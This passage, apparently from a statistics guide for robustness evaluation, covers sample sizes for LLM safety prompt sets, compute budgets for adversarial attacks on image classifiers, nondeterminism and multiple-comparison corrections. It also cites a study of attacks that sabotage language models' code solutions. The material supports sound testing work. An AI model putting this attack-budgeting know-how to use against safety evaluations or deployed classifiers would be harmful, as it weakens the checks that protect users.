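But this calculation assumes the two models received different prompts. A laboratory would normally send both models the same prompts, so the paired formula applies. If the new model fixes half of the old one's failures and adds none, ψ is only 0.5% and roughly 1,200 prompts are enough for a one-sided test. If the two models fail independently, the paired formula gives about 3,680, the same as the unpaired one. So 3,679 is close to the most prompts a paired experiment would need, and all the power figures in the table are probably too low for that design.

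The collections also measure different things, as Kaur acknowledges. XSTest contains 250 safe prompts that test whether a model refuses too often, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. The calculation uses only the number of prompts, so the table shows what a collection of a given size could detect, not how good its prompts are.

If the true failure rate is 1%, the probability of seeing no failures on AdvBench's 520 prompts is 0.5%. If the rate is 0.1%, the probability is 59%. A run with no failures is therefore strong evidence against a rate of 1% but almost no evidence against a rate of 0.1%. To keep the probability of seeing no failures below 5%, the tester needs 299 prompts for a true rate of 1% and 2,995 for a rate of 0.1%. The same calculation, which underlies the rule of three, gives a 95% upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate after 520 prompts without a failure.

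Kaur also compares two hypotheses about the harm rate. A clean run of 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely at a harm rate of 0.5% as at 1%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. The same run is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. For even rarer failures, Kaur concludes that no practical number of fixed prompts could certify a model, and that testers need a procedure more likely to find the failure if it exists. According to the preprint's introduction, current collections fall short by "three orders of magnitude" for rare harms. That holds only for the smaller collections and the strictest standard. At a rate of 0.001%, the largest collection falls short of the 5% standard by a factor of about 140.

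The sample size *n* is the number of independent trials. If an expert sends a model a hundred messages, each responding to the model's last answer, the expert has made one attempt to break it, so *n* is 1.

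## Working within limited hardware

Classifying a clean input takes one pass through the network, but attacking it can take thousands. An experimenter with a single graphics card therefore has to choose between testing more inputs and attacking each one more thoroughly.

### What a run costs

The computing time for an attack is roughly

inputs × steps × restarts × cost per pass

Here a pass means one gradient evaluation, made up of a forward calculation through the layers to get the class scores and a backward calculation to get the gradient. A restart repeats the whole search from another random starting point within the budget, in case the earlier search got stuck.

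Suppose a GPU can do 1,000 gradient evaluations a second on a given network. Attacking 1,000 images with 100 steps and five restarts per image takes 500,000 evaluations, or a little over eight minutes. Classifying the same images unperturbed takes less than a second.

Strong attacks take much more computation than clean predictions. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, count each forward or backward calculation as one query. In those units, a clean prediction takes one query, while an image that survives all of AutoAttack takes up to about 8,800. AutoAttack used up to 7,566 queries in their experiments, probably because it stops working on an image once the model misclassifies it.

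Running time depends on the total number of passes, and memory limits how many images the card can process at once. An attack needs much more memory than a prediction because, to calculate a gradient, the card has to store each layer's intermediate values until the backward calculation reaches that layer. The table shows how common changes affect an attack on a typical image network.

| Change | Memory needed | Time needed |
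|---|---|---|
| Twice as many inputs, steps or restarts | The same | Twice as much |
| Half as many images per batch | About half | The same or slightly more |
| Images twice as wide and twice as tall | About four times | About four times |

Scionis and colleagues used an NVIDIA H100 card with 94 GB of memory, but still processed only 100 to 250 ImageNet images at a time. For one network, they cut the batch from 250 to 100 when running AutoAttack. If a network doesn't fit in memory, it is better to reduce the batch size, which slows the run a little, than to shrink the images, which would change what the experiment tests.

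### Dividing a million gradient evaluations

Suppose the experimenter can afford one million gradient evaluations. These are three ways to spend them:

| Images | Steps per image | 95% interval if robust accuracy is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | ±1.0 points |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | ±3.1 points |
| 100 | 10,000 | ±9.8 points |

The experimenter can calculate the sampling error in advance, but the error from a weak search depends on the classifier.

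For ordinary adversarially trained networks, long searches find little that short ones miss. In a side analysis for RobustBench, Croce and colleagues replaced AutoAttack with a single attack that took 20 steps towards each of three wrong classes. Its results differed from the full evaluation's by less than 0.5 points on average. For such networks, testing 10,000 images at 100 steps is a good choice because the short search adds less error than testing fewer images would.

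For unusual networks, the strength of the attack matters far more than the number of images tested. AutoAttack left one k-winners-take-all network with an accuracy of 18.50%. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.40%. The adaptive attack by Tramèr and colleagues on this kind of defence needs two million forward passes per image, which is about the whole computing budget here. Attacking a handful of images that way would still give better evidence than attacking 10,000 weakly.

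If the experimenter knows little about the classifier, 1,000 images at 1,000 steps is a reasonable compromise. The 1,000 steps should not all go to one long search. Scionis and colleagues worked out how to divide a fixed number of queries among several attacks. Their procedure starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds the block of queries that improves the results most per query. It measures improvement on 17 training networks and then checks the chosen combination on 13 others. For a limit on the change per colour value and 4,000 queries per image, it chose:

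| Attack | Queries for the main search | Queries for restarts |
|---|---|---|
| FMN | 800 | 0 |
| APGD with cross-entropy | 700 | 100 |
| APGD with the DLR score | 700 | 1,700 |

FMN (fast minimum-norm) looks for the smallest change that causes an error. Scionis and colleagues adapted the APGD searches used here to do the same. A single run of this type of attack gives robust accuracy at every budget, whereas AutoAttack needs a separate run for each.

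Scionis and colleagues scored each combination by how close it came to the best result of all their attacks run at full length. On the 13 new networks, tripling the queries from 4,000 to 12,000 raised the average score only from 99.3% to 99.6%. With 12,000 queries, the combination matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of the 13. The comparison somewhat favours their method, since they designed the combinations to maximise this score and had to estimate AutoAttack's curve from a few budgets. The 13 networks also use the kinds of defence that standard attacks handle well.

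A pilot run can show whether a short search is enough. Suppose the experimenter attacks 200 images with 100 steps, and 100 survive. Attacking those 100 with a different method and 1,000 steps takes 100,000 evaluations, a tenth of the budget. If none breaks, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3% on the share of survivors that the longer search would break, or 1.5 percentage points of robust accuracy. The short search is then adequate, at least compared with this longer one. If 20 break, the short search is too weak, and the experimenter should test fewer images more thoroughly.

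### Attacking only the survivors

The simplest way to save time is to run quick attacks first, then run slow ones only on the images the classifier still gets right. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 800 of 1,000 clean images, and a 100-step attack makes it mislabel 400 of those. A 1,000-step attack then needs to run only on the 400 it still labels correctly.

| Plan | Gradient evaluations |
|---|---|
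| Both attacks on all 1,000 images | 1,100,000 |
| Both attacks on the 800 images that were right when clean | 880,000 |
| The short attack on 800 images, then the long one on the 400 survivors | 480,000 |

All three plans give the same robust accuracy, apart from random variation in the attacks, because an image that fails once counts as an error regardless of later results.

Images drop out of the test once an attack succeeds on them, so a robust classifier takes longer to test than a fragile one. Croce and colleagues timed AutoAttack on a single NVIDIA V100 card. The last column divides the total time by the number of images that survived, which assumes that those images took nearly all of the time.

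| Test set | Network | Images | Robust accuracy | Hours | Seconds per survivor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, limit per colour value | WRN-28-10 | 10,000 | 62.8% | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10, limit on total change | WRN-28-10 | 10,000 | 78.8% | 15.1 | 6.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-34-10 | 10,000 | 28.8% | 6.6 | 8.2 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 5,000 | 25.3% | 1.6 | 4.6 |

The CIFAR-100 network is larger than the CIFAR-10 ones, but testing it took about half as long because fewer than half as many images survived. At these speeds, attacking 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with AutoAttack would take about 70 minutes, and 200 images about 14 minutes.

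Some screening methods skip the attack. The Robustness Diagnostic Index, which Talluri includes in Auto-ART, measures how well a network's internal values separate the classes. Talluri reports that it is about 30 times faster than an attack and that its ranking of classifiers has a correlation (Kendall's τ) of at least 0.81 with AutoAttack's. For ten classifiers, a correlation of 0.81 would put about four of the 45 pairs in the wrong order. The index might help in choosing which of 50 networks to attack, but it doesn't identify the images an attack would make a network misclassify, so it can't supply a flip rate or robust accuracy. Talluri notes that researchers have validated it only on convolutional networks.

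### Estimating robust accuracy in two stages

Clean predictions take little compute, so the experimenter can measure clean accuracy on the whole test set and attack only a random sample of the correctly classified images. Robust accuracy is then clean accuracy multiplied by one minus the flip rate.

Suppose a classifier gets 94% of 10,000 clean images right, and an attack breaks 43% of a random 500 of those. The estimate is

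0.94 × (1 − 0.43) = 0.536, or 53.6%

Both figures have sampling error. If *a* is the clean accuracy on *N* images and *f* is the flip rate on *m* images, the half-width of the 95% interval is

1.96 × √((1 − *f*)² × *a*(1 − *a*)/*N* + *a*² × *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*)

In the example, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.0000018 + 0.000433), or 4.1 points. Nearly all of it comes from uncertainty in the flip rate, so measuring clean accuracy on more images would barely reduce it.

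The second data source helps little when clean accuracy is high. If the experimenter had drawn 532 images at random, attacked the 500 that were classified correctly when clean, and ignored the rest of the test set, the half-width would have been 4.2 points. The gain would be larger if the classifier got only 60% of clean images right. With the same flip rate, two stages would then give ±2.7 points, compared with ±3.2 points without the extra clean images.

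A quick attack on the whole test set improves the estimate much more. Suppose a 20-step attack on the 9,400 correctly classified images leaves 5,600 unbroken, which is 56% of the test set, and a 1,000-step attack on a random 500 of those 5,600 then breaks 20, or 4%. The estimate of robust accuracy is 0.56 × 0.96, or 53.8%, and the same formula gives a half-width of 1.3 points. The quick attack takes 188,000 gradient evaluations and the long one takes 500,000, or 688,000 in total.

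This design also keeps the estimate unbiased when the quick attack is weak, although the interval becomes wider. In the CIFAR-10 example from the discussion of weak attacks, 79.67% of images survived the original attack, but only 40.22% survived AutoAttack. If the experimenter ran the original attack on all 10,000 images and AutoAttack on 500 of the survivors, AutoAttack would succeed on about half of the 500. The estimate would still be near 40%, with a half-width of about 3.5 points.

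The 500 images must be a random sample of all the survivors, not the 500 on which the classifier was least confident.

### What published experiments used

Most recent papers attack only a sample of the test set unless it is small. Croce and colleagues use all 10,000 images in each CIFAR test set but a fixed random sample of 5,000 from ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. They publish the identifiers of those images so others can attack the same ones. Scionis and colleagues attack 1,000 images per network, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) runs AutoAttack on 1,024.

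To save computing, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used 25% of the CIFAR test images, reduced the number of attack steps from 100 to 40, and left out the FAB attack. Robust accuracy was about 0.5 points higher than on the RobustBench leaderboard. Either the weaker attack or the sample may explain this. At an accuracy near 50%, the result on a random 2,500 of the 10,000 images can easily differ from the result on the full set by up to 1.7 points. All the networks shared one fixed sample, so an easy sample would have raised most of their scores together.

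The choice of attack affects running time more than the choice of GPU does. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) reports times for several transferred attacks, in seconds per image, for perturbations built on a ResNet-50.

| Attack | NVIDIA L40 | Newer Blackwell card | Time for 1,000 images on the L40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PI-FGSM | 0.09 | 0.04 | 1.5 minutes |
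| S²I-FGSM | 1.2 | 0.8 | 20 minutes |
| DiffAttack | 18.3 | 10.9 | 5 hours |
| ACA | 115.3 | 63.2 | 32 hours |

The slowest attack took over 1,000 times as long as the fastest, while the newer card was only about twice as fast as the older one.

Thorough searches were slow on older hardware too. In *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019), attacking 500 CIFAR-10 images on one graphics card took about 18 hours with a long PGD search at a single perturbation budget, 55 hours with another existing attack and 150 hours with the paper's own method. DeepFool, a simpler attack, finished in under a minute but was the weakest.

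Tests of language models are often smaller. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) used 50 prompts for each combination of model, attack and task, partly because both the model under attack and the model that judges its answers must generate text for each attempt. The paper gives a margin of error of about 19 points, based on Hoeffding's inequality, which guarantees the stated coverage whatever the true success rate is. A Wilson interval for a 50% success rate would extend about 13 points on each side, which is still too wide to distinguish most attacks.

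### Classifiers that vote over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing classifies an input by a vote over many noisy copies, so each prediction takes one pass through the model per copy. Each attack step also takes many passes, because the attacker needs the gradient of the average output over the noise. That gradient has no simple formula, so *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) estimates it from a limited number of noisy copies.

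Researchers tried 1, 4, 8, 16, 64 and 128 copies per step when testing classifiers, and found that using more than 128 didn't make the attack substantially stronger. With 128 copies, each step takes 128 times as many gradient evaluations as it would with one copy, so a million evaluations would cover a 100-step attack on only 78 images.

The figure of 128 comes from two networks, one for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet, so an experimenter with another classifier should check it. A simple way is to attack a few dozen images repeatedly, doubling the number of copies each time, until the attack stops succeeding on more of them. Using one copy to save time weakens the attack and makes the classifier look more robust than it is.

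Salman and colleagues also tried estimating the gradient from the classifier's outputs alone. This saves time and memory because the card doesn't have to run a backward pass or store values for it. But the attack was weak, probably because the estimates were too noisy.

The number of noisy copies also affects the prediction itself. One copy is enough for a label alone. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2018) calculate how large a perturbation a noisy classifier can provably withstand, and they point out that more copies give a more precise result but require more computation.

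### When the same image gets a different answer

A network can give different answers to the same image on different hardware or software, and sometimes on the same machine. The cause is usually rounding. Computers store a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change a sum. In single precision, which keeps about seven digits, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0 because the 1 is rounded away, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A graphics card adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and for some operations the order depends on which calculations finish first.

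These differences are tiny, so they change the label only if the classifier's top two classes are almost tied. In *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025) tested this on a simple classifier that adds up 1,000 weighted values. They ran it 1,000 times on a point exactly on the boundary between two classes, and the label varied. They then moved the point away from the boundary in steps of a trillionth, and the label stopped varying after 700 steps. When they simulated other orders of addition, including ones that never occurred in the 1,000 runs, the label could still change up to 2,400 steps away. The range was wider at lower precision.

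Researchers have concluded that standard tests may overestimate the robustness of graph neural networks, which classify items in a network of connections, by up to 4.6% because the tests ignore the order in which numbers are added. That figure comes from a search for the worst possible order, and these networks rely heavily on operations whose order varies. Image classifiers seem less affected. Croce and colleagues report that such operations made no difference to accuracy on corrupted images in RobustBench.

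Other changes can matter more than the order of addition:

| Change | Effect on predictions |
|---|---|
| Precision | Half precision keeps about three digits instead of seven, so more near-ties change sides |
| Batch size | Usually only rounding differences, unless a bug lets images in a batch affect each other |
| Framework version | Small changes in how the software resizes images can change many inputs slightly |
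| Converting the network to another framework | Possibly large, if the conversion goes wrong |

Half precision needs about half as much memory as single precision, which helps on a small graphics card, but it can weaken an attack. If the software also calculates the error score in half precision, a wrong class's probability rounds to zero when its score is about 17 below the right class's, compared with about 104 in single precision. When this happens, the gradient can vanish, as it did in the example of a classifier with very large scores. Keeping the images and the error score in single precision avoids most of this problem.

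Croce and colleagues found that clean accuracy on 5,000 images varied by up to 0.16 percentage points, a net change of eight images, across versions of PyTorch and its image library. If the only changes were eight images going from right to wrong, the exact McNemar test would give p = 0.008 without any perturbation. Running the clean images in one version and the perturbed ones in another could therefore make a software difference look like a perturbation effect.

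The largest differences in the literature come from converting networks. In *Exploring Effects of Computational Parameter Changes to Image Recognition Systems*, Louloudakis, Gibson and colleagues (2022) classified 5,500 ImageNet images with versions of each network from four frameworks. The versions of one network, MobileNetV2, disagreed on 49% to 57% of the images. Changing the graphics card or the compiler's optimisation level changed no labels.

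Each framework supplied its own version of the network, often trained separately, so the weights differed and the 57% does not measure the effect of rounding alone. The figure is also suspiciously high. The versions have published accuracies of about 72%, so any two should both be right on at least 44% of images and disagree on at most 56%. At least one was probably working below its published accuracy, perhaps because of a mistake in preparing the images.

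In *Assessing Robustness of Image Recognition Models to Changes in the Computational Environment*, Louloudakis and colleagues converted a ResNet101 network from PyTorch to TensorFlow Lite, a framework for phones and other small devices. The original and converted networks gave different labels for 37% of images. Both networks came from the same weights, and rounding alone would probably change far fewer labels. Anyone who converts a network to fit it onto smaller hardware should compare its predictions on clean inputs with the original's before testing robustness.

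Running the clean inputs twice shows how many predictions change for reasons other than the perturbation. The experimenter should count the items whose predicted class changes between two runs with identical settings, then repeat the comparison while varying any setting that will differ between the real runs. If two clean runs of 1,000 images differ on one or two items, a perturbation that changes 45 is clearly having an effect. If they differ on 30, the experimenter needs to find the cause before interpreting the perturbed results. The clean and perturbed runs should use the same card, software, precision and batch size, which removes most of these differences.

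An attack's result also varies with its random seed. Croce and colleagues repeated AutoAttack with four seeds on four networks, and the standard deviation of robust accuracy was at most 0.018 points. When sampling error is several points, testing more images is a better use of time than running more seeds. Transferred attacks varied more in the paper that timed them, with a standard deviation over three seeds of up to 1.2 points for a single target network.

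### Stopping early

An experimenter who is short of computing time may check the results as they come in and stop when the p-value falls below 0.05. This produces too many false alarms, because each check is another chance for a random fluctuation to cross the line. If a perturbation breaks and repairs images equally often, the probability of at least one significant result depends on the number of equally spaced checks:

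| Checks | Probability of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |

Group sequential methods, which come from clinical trials, allow a fixed number of checks by making each one stricter, which keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. For five checks, Pocock's method requires a p-value below about 0.016 at every check. The O'Brien–Fleming method requires a p-value below about 0.000005 at the first check and relaxes to about 0.041 at the last. Pocock's method is more likely to stop very early, but to keep 80% power, its full run has to be about 23% larger than a run with a single check, compared with about 3% larger for O'Brien–Fleming.

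An e-value lets the experimenter check the results after every image. It starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1.4 for each broken image and by 0.6 for each repaired one. Images whose outcome doesn't change have no effect. The factors are 0.7/0.5 and 0.3/0.5, which compare the hypothesis that 70% of changes are breaks with the hypothesis that 50% are. If breaks and repairs are equally likely, the average factor is 1, and the probability that the e-value ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The experimenter can therefore stop and report harm as soon as it reaches 20.

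In the running example, with 35 broken items and 10 repaired, the e-value would end at about 790. It would typically reach 20 after about 21 changed items, or roughly 475 images, compared with 563 for a fixed-size test with 80% power. Some runs would take much longer. The test checks only for harm, and the experimenter must choose the assumed share of broken items among the changed ones, here 70%, before the run.

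For an attack that can only add errors, the experimenter is more likely to test robust accuracy against a threshold, and can safely stop once the remaining images can't change the result. In the earlier example of 625 images and a required robust accuracy of 40%, the classifier must classify at least 271 images correctly under attack to pass at the 0.05 level, so it can't pass once it has misclassified 355. A classifier with a true robust accuracy of 10% would reach that point after about 394 images.

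Stopping when the confidence interval is narrow enough is much less risky than stopping when a result is significant, because the interval's width depends mainly on the number of images.

Stopping a run at a deadline can bias the result. Images finish early if an attack succeeds on them and last if they withstand every attack, so the unfinished images are mostly robust ones. Leaving them out understates the classifier's robustness, and counting them all as robust overstates it. To avoid this, the experimenter can shuffle the images, divide them into batches, and run every attack on each batch before starting the next, so that a deadline leaves at most one batch unfinished.

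### What a 200-image run can support

Suppose an experimenter with one graphics card draws 200 CIFAR-10 test images at random. The classifier labels 188 of the clean images correctly. AutoAttack with a perturbation limit of 8/255 causes errors on 81 of those, leaving 107 correct, for a robust accuracy of 53.5% (95% interval 46.6% to 60.3%). In a separate run, random noise causes seven new errors and corrects two existing ones, so the exact McNemar test gives p = 0.18. The table lists possible statements about these results.

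| Sentence | Justified? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "AutoAttack at 8/255 left 107 of 200 random test images correctly classified." | Yes | It reports only what happened |
| "Robust accuracy at 8/255 is probably below about 60%." | Yes | Every broken image is a real failure, and a stronger attack could only lower the figure |
| "Robust accuracy at 8/255 is at least 46%." | No | AutoAttack may have missed perturbations |
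| "This noise reduces accuracy by less than 6 points." | Yes | Tango's 95% upper bound is about 5.5 points |
| "This noise does not affect the classifier." | No | The same data are consistent with a loss of 5 points |
| "The classifier is more robust than one with a published figure of 50%." | No | The interval includes 50% |
| "This training method produces robust networks." | No | The run tested only one network |

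The claim that noise reduces accuracy by less than 6 points is justified only if the experimenter planned to report an upper bound, or chose the 6-point margin before the run.

Even 10,000 images would not justify the last sentence in the table. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) studied certified robustness, which counts an input only if software can prove that its label won't change. Among ten networks trained from different random seeds, it found a standard deviation of 28.8% and a gap of 83% between the best and the worst. An earlier study of 50 ResNet50 networks found a standard deviation of only 0.1% in ordinary accuracy. Robustness measured by attacks may vary less than certified robustness. But for a claim about a training method, attacking 200 images on each of five networks is usually better evidence than attacking 1,000 images on one,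 and takes about the same attack time.

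## Comparing several classifiers, attacks or perturbation strengths

As an earlier example showed, the classifier with the highest accuracy under attack may not be the one that loses the least. The two questions also need different tests. Suppose three classifiers label the same 1,000 images, and an attack then runs separately against each one:

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Loss |
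|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 50% | 45 points |
| B | 88% | 52% | 36 points |
| C | 60% | 50% | 10 points |

B is the most accurate under attack, but C loses the least accuracy. C's smaller loss is not a reason to choose it, because A is just as accurate under attack and much more accurate on clean images. A small loss doesn't show that a classifier is good, since one that gave every picture the same label would lose no accuracy.

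The choice between A and B depends on how often attacks happen. If an attacker alters a share *q* of the inputs, A's overall accuracy is 95 − 45*q* and B's is 88 − 36*q*. B is better only if *q* is above 7/9, or about 78%, assuming that all errors are equally harmful. Carlini and colleagues point out that when attacks are rare and the errors they cause do little harm, a defence may not be worth any loss of clean accuracy.

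### A test for each question

To compare the accuracy of classifiers A and B under attack, the experimenter applies McNemar's test to their results on the attacked images. The test compares the number of images that only A got right with the number that only B got right. Suppose only A got 120 images right, only B got 140 right, both got 380 right and both got 360 wrong. Then *z* = 20 / √260 = 1.24 and p = 0.21, so the data don't show which classifier is more accurate under attack.

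To compare losses, the experimenter needs each classifier's outcome on the clean and attacked versions of every image. Each classifier gets a loss of 1, −1 or 0 on each image, as in the paired t-test described earlier. Subtracting B's loss from A's gives one score per image, and the average score is the difference between the two classifiers' average losses. A paired t-test then checks whether that average score differs from zero.

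In the example, the attack breaks 450 images for A and 360 for B. Suppose 270 of these are the same images, so 180 break only for A and 90 only for B. The average score is 0.09, or 9 points, with a standard error of 1.6 points. This gives *t* = 5.6 and a 95% interval of about 5.8 to 12.2 points. A clearly loses more accuracy than B, even though the test of accuracy under attack showed no difference between them.

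A paired permutation test does the same job without assuming that the average is close to normally distributed:

1. Calculate the average score.
2. For each image, flip a coin and reverse the sign of its score if the coin lands heads. This amounts to swapping the two classifiers' results on that image.
3. Calculate the average again, and repeat the coin flips 10,000 times.
4. Count the averages at least as far from zero as the real one, add 1, and divide by 10,001. The result is the p-value.

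The method assumes that, if the losses are equal, a score of +1 is as likely as −1. With 1,000 images it agrees closely with the t-test. For a worst-case attack every score is −1, 0 or +1, so both tests nearly match McNemar's test on counts of 180 and 90. With random noise, McNemar's test does not apply because scores can reach 2 or −2, since noise can make one classifier's correct prediction wrong and the other's wrong prediction correct on the same image.

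Testing each classifier's loss separately and comparing the p-values is a common shortcut, but it can mislead. Suppose noise breaks 24 images and repairs 10 for one classifier (p = 0.02), and breaks 20 and repairs 10 for another (p = 0.07). The losses differ by four images in 1,000, and if the changes fall on different images, the test on the scores gives p = 0.6. The two separate p-values therefore don't show that the noise harms only the first classifier.

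### Merging several attacks into one outcome per input

Running four attacks on a classifier produces four accuracies. Many papers test or rank classifiers on each attack in turn, or only on the attack that lowered accuracy the most. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, a report on a software library for attacks, recommends merging the attacks first so that each image has one worst-case outcome. AutoAttack also merges its attacks this way.

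His example has two images and two attacks. The first attack causes an error only on the first image, and the second only on the second. Each attack has an error rate of 50%, but an attacker who can try both on each image reaches 100%. With *n* images and *n* attacks that each cause an error on a different image, the worst single attack has an error rate of 1/*n*, although the error rate is still 100% when the attacker can try them all.

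Merging can also reverse a ranking, as with these two invented classifiers:

| Accuracy | Classifier D | Classifier E |
|---|---|---|
| Under attack X | 62% | 55% |
| Under attack Y | 58% | 56% |
| Under the worst single attack | 58% | 55% |
| Under X and Y merged | 45% | 52% |

D looks better on each separate row, but E is better against an attacker who has both methods, because the two attacks break mostly different images for D and mostly the same ones for E. Carlini and colleagues note that in practice the worst single attack often comes very close to the merged result. They still prefer merging, partly because separate results lead to unhelpful statements such as "D withstands X better and E withstands Y better", especially if one attack is weak. Merging also reduces the number of McNemar's tests for each pair of classifiers from one per attack to one.

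Only attacks with the same kind of budget and the same limit should be merged. Goodfellow also notes that merging assumes an attacker can try several methods on an input before choosing one, which may not hold if a service bans accounts that seem to be probing it. Random perturbations such as noise and blur should usually stay separate, because merging them measures performance under the worst of several conditions rather than under each one.

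### Several perturbation strengths

The order of two classifiers can change with the budget. At a budget of zero they are ranked by clean accuracy, so A beats B by seven points in the first example, but B is ahead at the budget of the attack. Scionis and colleagues measured these changes in ranking for 20 classifiers on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet. When they varied the limit on total change, 17 of the CIFAR-10 classifiers moved at least five places. When they varied the limit per colour value, all ten ImageNet classifiers moved at least two.

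One proposed ranking uses the whole curve of accuracy against perturbation budget. It compares each classifier with an imaginary one that is as hard to fool on each image as the group's most robust classifier for that image. A classifier's score is the area under its curve divided by the area under the imaginary classifier's curve, so the highest possible score is 1. The score doesn't require choosing a budget, but it depends on which other classifiers are in the group and includes budgets that may not matter to a particular user.

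For a significance test, it is better to name one budget before the run and plot accuracy at the others without testing each point.

### How false alarms multiply

Suppose an experimenter compares five classifiers under four kinds of noise at five strengths. There are ten pairs of classifiers and 20 conditions, which makes 200 tests. If all the classifiers were equally good, about ten of those tests would be significant at the 0.05 level. Even with ten independent tests, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, and it rises to 64% with 20.

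The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Holm's correction, also called Holm–Bonferroni, controls the same risk and never finds fewer differences. It works as follows:

1. Before the run, list the tests that belong together. These are called the family, and *k* is their number.
2. After the run, sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
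3. Compare the smallest with 0.05/*k*, the next with 0.05/(*k* − 1), the next with 0.05/(*k* − 2), and so on.
4. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold. That test and all those after it are not significant, even if a later p-value is below its own threshold.

To see why this works, suppose the null hypothesis is true for *j* of the tests. When the procedure reaches the first of these, at least *j* tests remain, so the threshold is at most 0.05/*j*. The probability that any of the *j* p-values falls below 0.05/*j* is at most *j* × 0.05/*j*, or 5%. The tests don't need to be independent, which matters because comparisons on the same images rarely are.

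The multi-agent coding study *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers* used this design. The researchers ran McNemar's test on the 164 pairs of outcomes for each of ten language models and applied Holm's correction to the ten tests within each of two prompting styles. These are the seven smallest p-values for one of the styles. The other three are all 1.

| Rank | Broken | Repaired | p | Threshold for 10 tests | Threshold for 20 tests |
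|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 0 | Below 0.0001 | 0.0050 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 37 | 2 | Below 0.0001 | 0.0056 | 0.0026 |
| 3 | 33 | 3 | Below 0.0001 | 0.0063 | 0.0028 |
| 4 | 33 | 4 | Below 0.0001 | 0.0071 | 0.0029 |
| 5 | 22 | 5 | 0.0011 | 0.0083 | 0.0031 |
| 6 | 24 | 9 | 0.0090 | 0.0100 | 0.0033 |
| 7 | 16 | 32 | 0.021 | 0.0125 | 0.0036 |

With ten tests, the first six results are significant and the procedure stops at the seventh, which has p = 0.021 and would have been significant if it were the only test.

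Whether the sixth result is significant depends on which tests count as the family. The paper states that there are ten tests per prompting style, but its table for each style lists 20, because every model ran in two versions of the workflow. With 20 tests in the family, 0.0090 is above the threshold of 0.0033 and the procedure stops one step earlier. The result also depends on the version of McNemar's test. The study used the exact test when fewer than 25 outcomes changed and the asymptotic test otherwise. With 24 changes in one direction and 9 in the other, the exact test would give p = 0.014, which is not significant even with ten tests, while the mid-p test gives 0.0090. The plan should therefore name the family and the version of the test.

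Correcting for many tests makes real differences harder to detect. To keep 80% power at a threshold of 0.005 instead of 0.05, an experiment needs about 70% more inputs. A non-significant result after Holm's correction is therefore even weaker evidence of robustness than one without correction. In another of the study's comparisons, the attack broke 11 solutions and repaired 3. This difference is not significant after correction, but the upper 95% bound on the loss is between 8 and 9 points.

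### Cochran's Q

Cochran's Q is a single test of whether several classifiers have the same accuracy on the same inputs. With two classifiers, it is the same as the asymptotic McNemar test. For *k* classifiers, let *G* be the number of inputs that one classifier gets right, *L* the number of classifiers that get one input right, and *T* the total number of right answers. Then

*Q* = (*k* − 1) × (*k* × ΣG² − *T*²) / (*k* × *T* − ΣL²)

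where the first sum runs over the classifiers and the second over the inputs. If the classifiers are equally accurate and there are enough inputs, *Q* follows a chi-squared distribution with *k* − 1 degrees of freedom.

A, B and C got 500, 520 and 500 attacked images right, so *T* is 1,520 and the numerator is 2 × 800 = 1,600. Suppose that on 400 images, some classifiers were right and others were wrong. The denominator is then 800, which gives *Q* = 2.0 and p = 0.37. Images that all three classifiers got right, or all three got wrong, do not affect *Q*.

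A significant *Q* shows only that at least one classifier differs from the others. Pairwise McNemar's tests with Holm's correction can identify which one, and an experimenter who already plans to run them doesn't need *Q*. The *Q* test also works for one classifier under several strengths of noise. It compares accuracies, not losses, so it can't replace the test on the scores.

### From one network to a training method

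These tests all treat each classifier as fixed, so they leave out the variation in training that Dietterich warned about. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found that the choice of training data, the starting weights and the training settings all affect results markedly. They write that a strong comparison of two methods should ideally repeat the trials while varying all of these, and that researchers cut corners because this takes too much computation.

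The variation between training runs can be larger than the sampling error. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports training runs of a language model that differed only in the random seed, which set some of the starting weights and the order of the data. The spread between runs was roughly twice the sampling error of the 1,000-item test. The ratio will differ for other models and tasks.

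A larger test set doesn't help separate the effect of the training method from the effect of the seed. Suppose two networks trained by the same method with different seeds happen to differ by 3 points in accuracy under attack. If exactly one of them is right on 26% of 10,000 images, McNemar's test gives *z* = 300 / √2,600 = 5.9. The networks do differ in accuracy, but the difference comes from the seeds.

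To compare training methods, the experimenter trains several networks with each method, using a different seed for each network, and attacks every network separately. Each network gives one number, its accuracy under attack, so the sample size is the number of networks, however many images each one labelled. Suppose five networks trained with one method have accuracies of 49, 50, 51, 52 and 53%, and five trained with another have 46, 47, 48, 49 and 50%. The means differ by 3 points, and an ordinary t-test on the ten numbers gives *t* = 3.0 and p = 0.02.

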